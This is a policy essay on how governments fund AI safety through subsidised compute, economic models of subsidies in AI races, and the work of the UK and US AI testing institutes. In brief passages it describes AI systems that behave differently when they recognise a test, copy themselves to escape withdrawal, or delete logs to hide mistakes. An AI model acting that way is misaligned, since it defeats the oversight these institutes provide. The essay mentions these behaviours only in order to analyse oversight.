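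Australian researchers also have to compete separately for funding and computing time. Garland puts the success rate for a main type of research grant at around 15 per cent. If the two decisions were independent, a project that needed both would have had about an 11 per cent chance when the computing scheme accepted three-quarters of applicants, and would have about a 7 per cent chance now. Strong teams tend to do well in both, so the real drop is probably smaller, but some teams will still be paying researchers who can't run their experiments. The Alignment Project avoids this by offering grants and computing together.

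Official priorities matter more when compute is scarce. NAIRR considers projects outside its focus areas only secondarily, so they have a fair chance when compute is plentiful but could easily get none in a shortage. Reviewers must also reject some good proposals, which is the part of their job they do worst. The UK's criteria include previous use of GPUs, so in a crowded round a newcomer from another field would struggle to compete with a laboratory that has run large models for years. This is a particular problem for AI safety, which needs newcomers more than most fields do.

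### Moving work from one machine to another

Suppose a company has 100,000 GPU hours of its own and plans to use 40,000 for safety tests and 60,000 for making its model more capable. The government gives it another 30,000 hours for safety tests. The company moves 30,000 hours of its planned tests to the public machine and uses the freed hours to train its model. It still does 40,000 hours of safety tests, but its capability work grows from 60,000 hours to 90,000, even though the public machine's usage log would correctly show that every hour went to safety tests.

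A university team that had planned only 2,000 hours of safety tests on its own chips could do the same thing, but only with those 2,000 hours. At least 28,000 of the 30,000 public hours would have to go to safety work that it couldn't otherwise have done. In general:

*extra safety work ≥ hours granted − safety hours the recipient had already planned*

This holds only if the recipient uses the grant as promised and could not have bought the rest of the computing time elsewhere. The second condition is a good reason to give computing time to teams with little of their own. NAIRR asks applicants to show that they need its resources, and the UK call gives credit for work that would be impossible without AIRR. In both cases, the applicant knows better than the reviewer how much the work depends on the grant.

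Even when the extra work is real, the funder sees only its stated purpose. The researchers who studied AI coding assistants found a weakness that developers can now fix but attackers can also exploit. Dahan and colleagues list "Benchmarking existing models for capabilities, security, and trust" as a single example of NAIRR's uses, and a team might well run all three tests in one afternoon. If the funder asked the team to divide its GPU hours between safety and capability, the team would have to make up the numbers.

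### Checks a funder can make

Funders can restrict a programme to universities and non-profits. This makes it harder to move work between machines, as in the example above, and keeps out companies that could pay, but it also excludes people who know how the largest models behave. The UK lets companies in but makes them share the cost. For development work close to a product, public compute can cover at most 45 per cent of a small company's project costs, so a company that wants £450,000 worth has to put in £550,000. A company is less likely to risk its own money on a project that exists only to win free compute. But it is more likely to risk that money on a better product than on a safety test whose benefits go to everyone else, so cost-sharing may improve additionality while pushing the programme towards capability.

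Publication is among the most common conditions on subsidised compute. NAIRR requires users to make their research products openly available, and EuroHPC, the European programme, admits companies if they commit to publishing their results. This requirement discourages some private capability work, because a company that hopes to get ahead of its competitors won't want to develop its best ideas where it has to publish them. It can't stop a university from publishing a better training method, which then helps every developer. Full publication of some security research could do harm, so a funder might let the team tell the affected developers first and publish after they have fixed the fault.

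A funder can also give access to particular models instead of raw chips. Credits for an existing model have narrower uses than GPU hours. They let researchers query the model thousands of times but are a poor way to train a new frontier model, although a team could use the model's answers as training data for another system. Antypas says that scientists can use the National Deep Inference Fabric to alter a model's internals as well as examine them. This is more useful to people who want to understand a model than to people who want to build one. Such a facility seems the most promising of these checks because what it can do partly determines who uses it, without officials having to guess anyone's intentions, though understanding a model can still help someone make it more capable.

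Officials who review usage can detect cheating more easily than dual use. The UK call sets usage quotas, and NAIRR requires progress reports. A log might show that one job ran on 1,000 GPUs for two weeks, or 336,000 GPU-hours, which suggests that the team was training a model. An official could then ask why, if the team had promised to test other people's models. But a safety team might also train a model with a hidden fault to see whether its methods can find it, and the log would look the same.

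Releasing compute in stages gives officials a natural time to question a team about its work. On one AIRR route, UKRI treats the first month as a trial for applicants who haven't used a smaller award, and releases the full allocation only after they have shown that the work is feasible and will scale. At that point, it could also ask a safety team what it has learned so far and who would use the result. An expert in the subject would learn more from that conversation than from the usage log, but each conversation takes time, and a programme with 800 projects would need many experts.

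Governments don't use such conditions much. Lavinda cites Bateyko and Levy, who analysed more than 40,000 American federal funding notices and read 407 that mentioned AI. Agencies promoted AI in these notices but rarely used grant conditions to govern how recipients would use it. Davies and Vipra found that most places they studied were exploring conditions on public compute. These usually concerned publication and licences, while arrangements to share profits or restrict commercial use were relatively rare.

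### Whether the state should own the machines

Some supporters of public compute want governments to own much more than a few supercomputers. *The National Security Case for Public AI*, which the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator published in 2024, proposed publicly owned and operated cloud services, data and models, along with utility-style regulation of private AI companies. It argued that a state with its own systems would not depend on a single supplier or on the views of that supplier's owner, and that its staff would be better at judging what contractors offered. Davies and Vipra add that, without public compute, researchers who want large machines leave for the companies that have them, which weakens independent testing.

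Lockwood replied furiously to the Vanderbilt proposal in *A critique of the call for public AI*. He works in the AI infrastructure business and has worked in government supercomputing, so he has a stake in the question but also knows both sides of it. His main objection is that governments can't attract leading AI engineers just by offering larger salaries, because good people also want a clear mission and colleagues who work at their level. He adds that writers on government policy often describe an industry that has already changed, since six months is a long time in AI.

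Lockwood also thinks that the United States already has a better model. The Department of Energy and the National Science Foundation rely on contractors to run laboratories and on companies such as IBM to build the machines. He thinks bringing this work inside government would add compliance costs and oversight and slow it down. This is a strong argument against a state that tries to do everything from chips to chatbots, but not against NAIRR, which is much closer to the partnerships he praises.

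He is less convincing when he says that companies will work on hunger and disease anyway because starving people are bad for profits. A company that ended a famine would collect very little of the benefit, just as a developer collects little of the benefit of preventing a disaster.

Davies and Vipra, who support public compute, provide the best evidence that governments buy it slowly. They found that traditional buying cycles for public supercomputers often lasted over five years and favoured general-purpose processors over the chips that AI needs. If a pound bought twice as much computing every two years, a ministry that fixed its design four years before delivery would get a quarter of the computing that the same money could buy at delivery. The ministry may also order the wrong thing. The people Davies and Vipra interviewed said that most researchers and start-ups need small clusters of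 GPUs and help with software, while press coverage focuses on enormous machines. The UK paused one such machine, which was estimated to cost £900 million over five or six years.

Some safety research can be done on older machines than building frontier models requires. NAIRR's list in January 2026 still included 472 V100s, which are two generations older than the H100. A student could use one to study how a small model represents a lie, though no frontier developer would want them. A cheap, slightly outdated cluster might go mostly to safety and basic research without rules reserving it for them, since companies would have little reason to compete for it. It would not be adequate for testing the largest models, however, and some dangerous abilities may appear only in those.

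Public ownership of the machines also doesn't guarantee that researchers can use them. The companies that paused their NAIRR offers could do so because their contributions were voluntary, but the British government also reserves the right to pause any AIRR project when a high-priority one or an "urgent national requirement" needs the computer. In either case, a safety team in the middle of a six-month experiment would lose access. The team could protect itself by splitting the work between a public machine and prepaid commercial credits, but it would need an engineer who could move the experiment between them, which again raises Lockwood's problem of finding the people.

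## Can subsidies make developers safer?

A funder can't easily see what a grant of compute does, but it might change what developers do with their own machines. Even a small change in frontier developers' behavior could matter more than a large grant to a university. One obstacle is the safety tax, the performance, time or money a developer gives up to make a system safer. A subsidy could reduce that sacrifice, or it could just help every developer race faster. Economists and other researchers have studied this with mathematical models in which developers pursue their own interests and the researcher changes one price or rule at a time.

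### Cheaper compute in a race

Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, model a race in which developers buy compute and divide it between performance and safety. Better performance raises a developer's chance of winning a prize of fixed value. More safety lowers the chance of a disaster, in which nobody gets the prize and every developer suffers a loss. Each developer's compute produces performance and safety as follows:

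*p = B × Y^β*

*s = A × X^α ÷ p^θ*

- *Y* is the compute the developer spends on performance, and *X* is the compute it spends on safety.
- *p* is the system's performance.
- *s* is the odds that the developer doesn't cause a disaster. If *s* is 4, the odds are 4 to 1, or an 80 per cent chance of safety.
- *B* and *A* measure how productive the developer is at performance and at safety.
- *β* (beta) is the percentage by which performance rises when performance compute rises by 1 per cent, and *α* (alpha) is the same for safety.
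- *θ* (theta) is the percentage by which the odds of safety fall when performance rises by 1 per cent. A high *θ* means a large safety tax. It can be negative if only safe systems perform well in the market, as may be true of self-driving cars.

If the developers are identical and pay the same price for compute, a higher price makes a disaster less likely exactly when *θ* is greater than *α/β*. This is because multiplying both kinds of compute by *c* multiplies a developer's odds of safety by *c^(α − θβ)*. If *α* and *β* are both 0.5, *α/β* is 1. Doubling all compute when *θ* is 0.5 multiplies the odds by 2^0.25, an increase of about 19 per cent. When *θ* is 1.5, it multiplies them by 2^−0.25, a fall of about 16 per cent. A developer that began with an 80 per cent chance of avoiding a disaster would end up with an 83 per cent chance in the first case and a 77 per cent chance in the second.

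This calculation fixes the split between safety and performance, but real developers could change it. At a *θ* of 1.5, a developer that doubles its performance compute needs 2.8 times as much safety compute to stay equally safe, and a rival may not give it time to add that much. Jensen and colleagues therefore used a computer to adjust each developer's choices until none could do better by changing. Their rule about *θ* held at the values they tried, but they didn't prove it for all values.

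If *θ* is above *α/β*, vouchers without conditions and tax breaks on chips make a race more dangerous, and a tax on compute would make it safer. But *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (Faivre and Cen, 2026) lists leakage as one of the problems with taxes, since developers could move their training to a country without the tax.

Nobody knows which side of the line AI is on. Researchers have studied in detail how performance grows with compute, but there is far less research on safety. Jensen and colleagues cite one case where cheaper compute might help, an experiment in which language models became more helpful and more harmless at similar rates as they grew. That experiment measured how chatbots answer people, so it is weak evidence about *θ* for a system capable enough to escape its developer's control.

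### Helping one developer

A government could also subsidise a single developer. In the model, a large enough subsidy brings the chance of a disaster as close to zero as the government likes. The other developers can no longer compete, so the favoured one doesn't have to spend on performance to stay ahead and can use its cheap compute for safety. This assumes that the developer cares about performance only as a way to win. One that wanted a more capable system for its own sake, or could sell it for more, might keep spending on performance. The subsidy would also create a near-monopoly in a powerful technology, and companies would lobby hard to get it.

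Unless *θ* is low, a small cut in the price one developer pays for compute makes a disaster more likely, and only a much larger cut makes it less likely. In most of their comparisons, Jensen and colleagues let the favoured developer pay half as much for compute as its rival, a difference they don't consider extremely large. According to *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026), Anthropic spent $5.56 billion on compute and infrastructure in the second quarter of 2026. At that rate, paying half would cost a government about $11 billion a year, and more if Anthropic responded by buying more compute. So the subsidies most governments could afford might either raise or lower the risk of a disaster.

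It also matters which developer gets the money. If the safety tax is fairly high, it is better to subsidize the more productive developer, because a close race encourages both to skimp on safety. If the tax is higher still, it is best to subsidize neither. If the tax is low and any developer could cause a disaster, it is better to subsidize the less productive developer, because subsidizing the other can push it to skimp on safety.

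Subsidising the more cautious developer improves safety if only the winner of the race can cause a disaster and the rival thinks that safety is trivially easy. But subsidising a developer that is only somewhat more cautious than its rival often reduces safety, because the rival cuts corners to keep up and the cautious developer may be unable to make up for that. If the developers differ in how bad they think a disaster would be, it is often better to subsidise the less cautious one. Its lead then lets it take more care, while the cautious rival still refuses to compromise much on safety. A government could hardly announce such a policy, though, because developers would then have a reason to appear reckless.

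To use these results, a government would have to know:

- how quickly performance and safety improve with compute, and how much harder safety becomes as performance rises;
- whether a developer that loses the race can still cause a disaster;
- which developer gets the most performance from its compute;
- how difficult each developer thinks safety is, and how costly it thinks a disaster would be;
- how large a subsidy would make the others stop competing.

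The government in the model knows all of this. A real government might learn some of it from the developers, but they would have billions of dollars at stake and therefore a reason to slant their answers. No one can tell the government the value of *θ* for systems that haven't been built yet.

### Rewards and penalties between rivals

A government could reward careful developers or penalise careless ones instead of changing the price of compute. *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2021) compares the two in a race that lasts many rounds. Teams that skip precautions move faster than teams that pay for them, but risk a disaster that wipes out their gains. Over time, teams tend to copy whichever approach has done better.

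The incentives in this model come from other teams. A careful team can slow down a careless rival, for instance by reporting it to the authorities or refusing to work with it, or it can speed up another careful team by sharing knowledge or staff. Either choice also slows the careful team down somewhat.

If careless teams move 1.5 times as fast, the outcome depends on the chance that skipping precautions leads to a disaster:

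| Chance of disaster | What teams do without incentives | What is best for the teams as a group |
|---|---|---|
| Above 78% | take precautions | take precautions |
| 33–78% | skip precautions | take precautions |
| Below 33% | skip precautions | skip precautions |

Incentives are needed only in the middle range of risk, where penalties usually reduce carelessness at least as well as rewards do. A penalty can help even if the team that imposes it loses as much speed as its target, whereas a reward has to speed up the recipient more than it slows the giver. But very effective penalties, unlike rewards, also suppress careless work when the risk is low and the group would be better off moving fast. Han and colleagues therefore suggest rewards when nobody knows the risk, and penalties when it is clearly high.

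That advice depends on whose losses count. Moving 1.5 times as fast is worthwhile for the group if the teams keep the prize at least two times in three, which puts the line at a 33 per cent risk of disaster. This calculation leaves out harm to everyone else. If each disaster also did outsiders as much harm as the prize was worth, the line would fall to 17 per cent, and if it did nine times as much, to 3 per cent. Penalties would then go too far over a much smaller range of risks. For disasters that mostly hurt outsiders, Han and colleagues' model therefore gives a weaker reason to prefer rewards than it first appears to.

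### Developers who think the risk is small

Economists often recommend a Pigouvian tax, a charge equal to the harm an activity does to others. In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026, first issued in 2023) show why such a tax may fail for AI. In their model, developers are more optimistic than the rest of society, and the regulator can't observe developers' beliefs.

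For example, a new system might be worth £50 million to its developer and to society, but could also do £1 billion of harm to outsiders. Society puts the chance of that harm at 10 per cent, so the expected harm is £100 million and the developer should not release the system. The developer thinks the chance is 1 per cent. Even if it must pay for any harm, it expects to pay only £10 million, so it releases the system.

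The regulator could charge ten times the harm, so that this developer would expect to pay £100 million. But another developer might agree with society's estimate of 10 per cent and have a system worth £200 million. It should release that system, but it wouldn't, because under the tenfold charge it would expect to pay £1 billion. To set the right charge, the regulator would have to know which developer was the optimist. Guerreiro and colleagues find that taxes on expected harm generally fail as well. They note that the economist Joshua Gans reaches the opposite conclusion in a model without such hidden disagreements. In an earlier version of their paper, they also stressed that the taxes are hard to apply when limited liability protects developers from paying in full.

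A bonus for avoiding accidents has the same weakness as a fine, because an optimistic developer expects to collect it without changing anything. Paying for a specific precaution works better. Suppose a safety test costs £2 million. A worried developer might value the test at £1.5 million and an optimist at £100,000, so the first needs a subsidy of £500,000 and the second needs £1.9 million. An offer of £2 million persuades both, though the government overpays, especially for the worried developer. The government also has to know which test is worth running, which is the same problem the official with £10 million faced.

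Guerreiro and colleagues recommend controlling the release itself. The regulator first decides whether the developer may release the system widely or must try it with a limited group of users. After a trial, the regulator uses the results to approve or withdraw the system. It doesn't need to know what the developer believes, though it still needs its own estimate of the risk. Similarly, more than 50 financial regulators have let companies test products on a limited number of customers since Britain's Financial Conduct Authority started its scheme in 2015. Developers sometimes limit a release voluntarily, as Anthropic did with its Claude Mythos model in April 2026.

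A subsidy could cover the revenue that a developer loses by first trialling a system with a small number of users. But the trial is useful only if the system behaves the same way with a thousand users as with a hundred million, and if the developer can still withdraw it. A system that can recognise a test might behave differently during the trial, and the developer might be unable to withdraw a system that can copy itself to other machines.

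### The same safety, paid for by different people

For ordinary accidents, fines and subsidies can produce the same amount of safety. In Tsoy's model of one provider and several firms that use its chatbot, how much safety training the firms do depends only on the ratio of accident costs to training costs. A fine that doubles accident costs therefore has the same effect as a subsidy that halves training costs.

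Suppose that doubling the training data halves the number of accidents, and that a firm spends £100,000 on training. Tsoy's formula then gives these figures:

| | No intervention | Fines double the cost of each accident | Subsidy pays half of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total spent on safety training | £100,000 | £141,000 | £141,000 |
| Firm's share of that | £100,000 | £141,000 | £71,000 |
| Firm's accident costs, including fines | £100,000 | £141,000 | £71,000 |
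| Firm's total cost | £200,000 | £283,000 | £141,000 |
| Effect on the government's budget | none | gains £71,000 | pays £71,000 |

The subsidy costs £71,000 but adds £41,000 of training, because the government also pays for half of the training the firm would have done anyway. Fines avoid that waste, but they make the chatbot less profitable, so firms may adopt it more slowly. Tsoy suggests that a government could recover part of a subsidy's cost by taxing the companies that benefit.

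A subsidy to the wrong company might not improve safety. If the government pays the provider to do more safety training while the firms still do some of their own, the firms cut back by an equivalent amount and the chatbots end up exactly as safe as before, although the firms duplicate less work. If the firms have stopped doing safety training, the subsidy does make the chatbots safer.

A minimum safety standard costs the government less than a subsidy, and in Tsoy's model it works as long as it is stricter than what firms already do. If it is too strict, firms may stop using the chatbot or the provider may leave the market. Tsoy assumes that audits work perfectly and leaves out catastrophic risk. Both simplifications make fines look more effective than they would be against a disaster that could bankrupt the developer.

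### Who should give up the compute

If a developer does more safety research, it has less compute for other uses. Gan asks whether that compute should come from customers or capability research. The model follows one developer for 18 months, from when AI can automate programming until it outperforms the best human experts. At the start, 50 per cent of compute goes to capability research, 5 per cent to safety research and 45 per cent to customers. Total compute doubles every six months.

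Taking compute from customers immediately reduces their service but delays nothing. Taking it from capability research instead gives safety researchers more time before each new level of capability, so in the baseline each unit moved reduces the danger 25 per cent more. But customers then wait longer for better models and for the chips that capability research will no longer need once the 18 months are over.

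The answer depends on how much of the developer's compute customers could use at that point. If they could use more than 63.5 per cent, they would lose a lot by waiting, and taking the compute from them now would do less harm. If they could use less, some of the compute should come from capability research too. Customers would get 95 per cent if all the freed chips could serve them, and 45 per cent if none could.

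In the main case, customers give up 11.5 per cent of the service they would have received during the 18 months. If the developer keeps the same split throughout, this raises safety research from 5 to 14.8 per cent of compute and cuts the chance of a catastrophe from 75 to 58 per cent. Spending more at the beginning works better, because early safety knowledge protects everything that follows. The best plan of this kind starts with more than a third of compute on safety, returns to 5 per cent by the midpoint of capability development, and cuts the chance of a catastrophe to 51 per cent. Letting the developer also slow capability research lowers that chance by less than one more percentage point.

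The 75 per cent risk and the 24-point reduction from more safety compute depend on Gan's assumptions, and are not evidence of the true values. Gan took the 75 per cent from an example by the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development. Gan based the effectiveness of safety research on a second judgement in the same example, interpreting it to mean that a 12-month pause at the start would lower the risk to 40 per cent. If the initial risk is 25 per cent instead, the plan lowers it to 14 per cent. The plan removes about half of the accumulated danger in both cases because Gan assumes that safety research is equally effective in each. Gan also assumes that the danger ends after the 18 months. In a variant where it continues, a fixed split at the same cost to customers leaves the chance of a catastrophe above 99 per cent.

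The 63.5 per cent threshold doesn't depend on the initial risk, but it is sensitive to other assumptions. If customers' benefit from extra compute diminishes more slowly than Gan assumes, the threshold falls to 43 per cent, and customers should give up compute even if they can't use any of the freed chips. If the benefit diminishes faster, the threshold rises above 100 per cent, and capability research should always contribute. Asking customers to give up more compute also raises the threshold, since each further cut hurts them more.

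Where extra safety compute should come from also depends on how a developer already divides its compute. If capability research takes more than 64 per cent, slowing it slightly causes so little delay that it should give up some compute in any case. Anthropic's accounts imply that at least 73 per cent of its compute spending in the first half of 2026 went to something other than serving paying customers. Gan concludes that extra safety compute at Anthropic should come from capability research. This is plausible but not certain, because the 73 per cent includes free users and the company's own use of its models, so the share for capability research may be below 64 per cent.

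### Where the models agree

Cheaper inputs don't reliably make the final system safer. In Jensen and colleagues' model, developers may simply race harder, and in Tsoy's, other firms may cut back. Tsoy, like Han and colleagues, finds that rewards and penalties can both increase safety, but that penalties are more likely to discourage useful development. These two models have little else in common, so their agreement is some evidence for the finding.

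Most of the other conclusions depend on quantities that nobody has measured properly, and some would be much easier to measure than others:

| Decision | What it depends on | How someone might measure it |
|---|---|---|
| Whether to make compute cheaper | whether *θ* is above *α/β* | repeat the same safety tests on increasingly capable models |
| Which developer to subsidise | *θ*, and how developers differ in productivity and caution | partly from accounts; developers can misstate their beliefs |
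| Whether to use rewards or penalties | the chance of a disaster | no record of such disasters to learn from |
| How large a fine to set | how likely the developer thinks harm is | the developer can hide it |
| Who gives up compute | how compute is split, and how much customers could use later | audited records for the split; forecasts for the rest |

None of these papers evaluates a real subsidy that a government tied to a developer's safety conduct, so their predictions are untested in practice. Jensen and colleagues leave one obvious version of such a subsidy, a discount on compute in return for a safety commitment, to future research.

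### A discount with a condition

Their equations still show that a subsidy could make a developer safer if it required a minimum share of compute to go to safety. Suppose *θ* is 1.5, the unfavourable case, and a developer uses 20 units of compute for safety and 80 for performance. A discount lets it double the total to 200. If it keeps the same split, its odds of avoiding a disaster fall by 16 per cent. If the government requires it to use at least 26 per cent for safety, the odds rise slightly. At 40 per cent they rise by almost half, and the developer still has 120 units for performance, 50 per cent more than before. It would have good reason to accept, and the government wouldn't need to know *θ* exactly. But rivals might cut corners on safety to keep up, so the race as a whole could still become more dangerous.

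The condition also requires someone to check the 40 per cent. Gan reports that Anthropic plans its compute as a single pool and doesn't assess it by workload. Its estimate that about 6 per cent of research compute went to safety rests on staff's best efforts to label one week of work. Any developer paid according to its safety share would have a reason to label more work as safety, as with a tax credit for safety research. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six AI and chip companies signed in September 2026, provides for independent auditors but sets no amount of compute for safety research that they could check.

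Buying a larger share outright would be expensive. At Anthropic's spending in the second quarter of 2026, moving from 5 to 14.8 per cent would cost about $540 million in compute every quarter, well over ten times the Alignment Project fund. Developers have sometimes promised such shares without a subsidy. In 2023, OpenAI pledged 20 per cent of the compute it had secured by then to research on aligning superintelligent systems, spread over four years. A government that paid for such a promise might be funding work the company had already decided to do.

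Testing a condition on smaller developers first would be cheaper, and there are too few frontier developers for a randomized trial. A government could offer 40 start-ups discounted compute and require half of them, chosen by lottery, to let an outside team test their models before release. A second team would then run the same secret tests on all 40 released models. The difference between the two groups would show whether the condition had made the models safer or had only produced paperwork. But because start-ups don't compete for one enormous prize, the trial would show whether developers comply with a condition, not how their rivals respond in a race.

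## Can the state produce safety knowledge itself?

A trial like that would need testers who don't work for the start-ups. Britain and the United States already employ such people in government institutes that test AI models. A state with its own testers can find out some of what it needs to know itself, rather than relying entirely on what applicants and developers choose to tell it.

### What a tester can see that a grant-maker can't

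Grant-makers learn mostly from proposals and papers, few of which concern unreleased models. In May 2026, the US government's testing centre signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that let its staff examine models before and after release. Developers may supply versions with the safeguards reduced or removed, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing*. These versions help testers find out what a model can do, because a model that refuses to write a program for breaking into a bank may still be able to write one.

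A public institute can also compare models from different companies. Suppose five developers' models all have the same fault, such as deleting a log to hide a mistake, and it occurs on average once in every 500 runs. If each developer does 500 runs on its own model, each has a 37 per cent chance of never seeing the fault and another 37 per cent chance of seeing it exactly once, which is easy to dismiss as a fluke. An institute that did all 2,500 runs would expect to see it five times and would have less than a 1 per cent chance of missing it. It would also learn that the fault affects more than one company's models, which is a good reason to fund research on it publicly.

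Some tests depend on official secrets. Whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon depends partly on which steps were difficult in earlier weapons programmes, and governments have good reason not to publish that. According to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, Josh Gottheimer, a Democratic congressman, argues that outside testers can help developers but can't replace government reviews, because they lack the capacity and security clearances.

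Finally, an institute can hire people whose knowledge can't be written down in a report. Hayek wanted to leave decisions to the "man on the spot", and a government can sometimes hire that person. Jade Leung, the UK institute's chief technology officer, previously led the governance team at OpenAI and also advises the prime minister on AI. But such people's knowledge of a developer goes out of date after they leave it, so the institute has to keep recruiting.

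### Two institutes

The UK's AI Security Institute opened in November 2023. Its American counterpart, part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), was called the AI Safety Institute under President Biden and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) for most of President Trump's second term. By October 2026, it had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), because Trump had started to call AI "super intelligence".

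In the table, the British budget figure comes from the AI Security Institute itself, and the American figure comes from the Associated Press's *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, published in November 2026.

| | UK institute | US centre |
|---|---|---|
| Annual budget | £66m | $10m |
| Legal basis | directorate of the science and technology ministry | unit of the Commerce Department |
| Access to unreleased models | voluntary | voluntary, under agreements with at least five developers |
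| What it publishes | test results, research papers, free testing software | guidelines, a research blog, few model assessments since June 2026 |
| Head in late 2026 | Henry de Zoete | an acting director |

The British institute's budget is about eight times that of its American counterpart and pays for more than 100 technical staff. Even so, the Coefficient Giving grant to Resolution would cover the British budget for nearly two years.

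The two bodies also have somewhat different jobs. The UK institute says it researches what advanced AI can do and how to reduce the risks. The US centre is meant to be the industry's main point of contact with the government, according to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. It leads unclassified tests for risks such as cyberattacks and chemical weapons, and works with the military and intelligence agencies on others. It is also meant to guard American technology against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments, so it is partly an advocate for the industry it tests.

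### What they have found, and who knew already

In early December 2026, the UK institute published results for GPT-6.2 Astra, a new OpenAI model. The institute had designed a series of hacking tests that it expected to use for months, but the model solved the hardest one in 5 hours and 18 minutes, using about $50 of computing, according to TRT Haber's Turkish news report *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*. It also used attack methods that the institute had never seen in its tests. De Zoete said that models had got past these obstacles the first time the institute tried them. The result is therefore a lower limit on the model's ability, because a test that a model passes straight away can't measure how much more it could do.

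OpenAI must have known some of this already. It replied that the institute had tested a pre-release version, and that the public version has stricter safeguards against risky hacking requests. A company that builds such safeguards presumably expects its model to be good at hacking. But the reply, as reported by TRT Haber, includes no measurement by OpenAI to compare with the institute's. METR, an American non-profit that measures the length of tasks AI agents can complete, has the skills to run tests of this general kind, but like the institute, it would have needed OpenAI's permission to test the model before release.

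The state had a clearer advantage in acting on the result. The National Cyber Security Centre, part of the British intelligence agency GCHQ, warned that risk assessments from 2025 or earlier were probably out of date and told organisations to disconnect anything that didn't need to be online. Its deputy technology chief, Peter Haigh, admitted that only the urgency of this advice was new. Still, a warning from GCHQ probably reaches a hospital's IT department faster than a university paper would. This one came two weeks after the model went on sale and would have been more useful before then.

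The AI Security Institute also compared the hacking skills of leading closed models with those of leading open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Two recent open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well as the best closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months.

METR or a university could probably have made this comparison, since it concerns models that were already on the market. The institute's main contribution was to keep measuring long enough to show that the gap was shrinking. It has also done research that doesn't seem to need a government, including large experiments on how AI models persuade people, published in *Science*.

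The two hacking results can be combined to estimate when an open-weight model might match the hacking skills of GPT-6.2 Astra, which came out in mid-November 2026. If the gap stays at four to seven months, this could happen between March and June 2027. OpenAI's safeguards would then offer much less protection, because people who download a model can remove its safeguards. This projection is rough, since the gap comes from earlier models and different skills may spread at different speeds. But it gives a funder a reason to prefer defences that work even when the attacker controls the model.

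The public can't see the details of the findings most likely to be new. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) credits the institute with finding dozens of vulnerabilities in frontier models before release. Many were probably new to the developers, who would have had good reason to fix any serious weakness they already knew about before launch. But the number alone doesn't show how serious the vulnerabilities were, and publishing the details too early would help attackers.

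The institute's testing software, Inspect, is easier to judge. The institute gives it away, and several other national institutes and independent evaluators use it, including some in the United States. That makes it a public good, and a company that paid to build it would have captured little of the benefit.

### Access that a company or a president can withdraw

Cavanaugh and Camilleri point out that the UK institute can't legally compel a company to share a model. AI developers in the United States can also refuse. By contrast, the US federal road safety agency crashes cars into walls with dummies inside, publishes the data and sets national standards.

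In September 2026, the UK institute lost access to some of the models it most wanted to test. Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models* reports that Anthropic didn't give the institute Claude Mythos 5.1, which the company said was "only available to a set of U.S. organizations". Later that month, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from the institute until American agencies had reviewed them. According to Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, this was the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model.

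The company may have had little choice. Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency* reports that the US government had blocked the company earlier in the year from releasing its latest models to any foreign national. A senior American official defended the request by saying that the companies were American and the White House wanted to secure US systems first. The aim is reasonable, since an ally's testing team is one more place from which a dangerous model could leak.

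The British played down the damage. De Zoete wrote to a parliamentary committee that the institute still had early access to some of the world's most capable models and had tested GPT-6 Astra before its release. The government said the institute was still working closely with the American authorities and both companies. Access returned after 17 days, and the December result shows the institute was again testing important models before release.

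Even a short delay could leave the British little or no time to test a model before launch. Under an executive order that Trump signed on 2 June 2026, developers can give the US government access to a model for up to 30 days before they share it with other trusted partners. If the US government uses all 30 days, the British have ten days left for their own tests when a developer finishes a model 40 days before launch, and none when it finishes 30 days before.

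Voluntary access also gives developers some influence over the institute, beyond any they gain by contributing to the Alignment Project. The December result is mild evidence that the institute doesn't hold back, though a developer may not much mind a finding that its model is powerful. A finding that a developer's favourite safety method doesn't work would be stronger evidence.

### Pay, departures and changes of government

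Governments pay less than AI companies. Cavanaugh and Camilleri say that the UK institute has attracted top technical people anyway, which suggests that Lockwood was too pessimistic about public employers, or at least about this one. Keeping them is harder. The institute has to compete with companies, and it has also lost people, including its chief scientist, to the non-profit Resolution.

In the United States, politics has done more damage than pay. In April 2026, the White House asked a former Anthropic researcher to resign days after he started as head of CAISI. Some officials thought this was because of the administration's feud with Anthropic, according to *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a Wall Street Journal report in the Hindustan Times. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, as Bennet reported in *Chris Fall Steps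 Down as CAISI Director* (2026). Since then, Arvind Raman, the director of NIST, has run both NIST and CAISI.

CAISI's instructions changed almost as often as its leaders. On 5 May, it announced new agreements in NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reported that its older agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic had been renegotiated and were still in force. The White House then told the centre to take the announcement down. In June, officials including the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, told it to stop publishing assessments of models while the administration carried out Trump's new order.

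The halt wasn't complete, because NIST's website lists an assessment of GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released after the instruction. But in November the Associated Press still described the centre as having stopped publishing its research. The government finished a voluntary framework for testing frontier models in August but had not released it when CBS News published *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* in September.

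In October, the administration was planning to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, where they would report to Cairncross and to Trump's science adviser. A White House official cited coordination problems with the Commerce Department, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*. Some people outside the government think being closer to the president could bring the centre more money and influence. Critics worry that officials will soften or bury findings that embarrass the industry.

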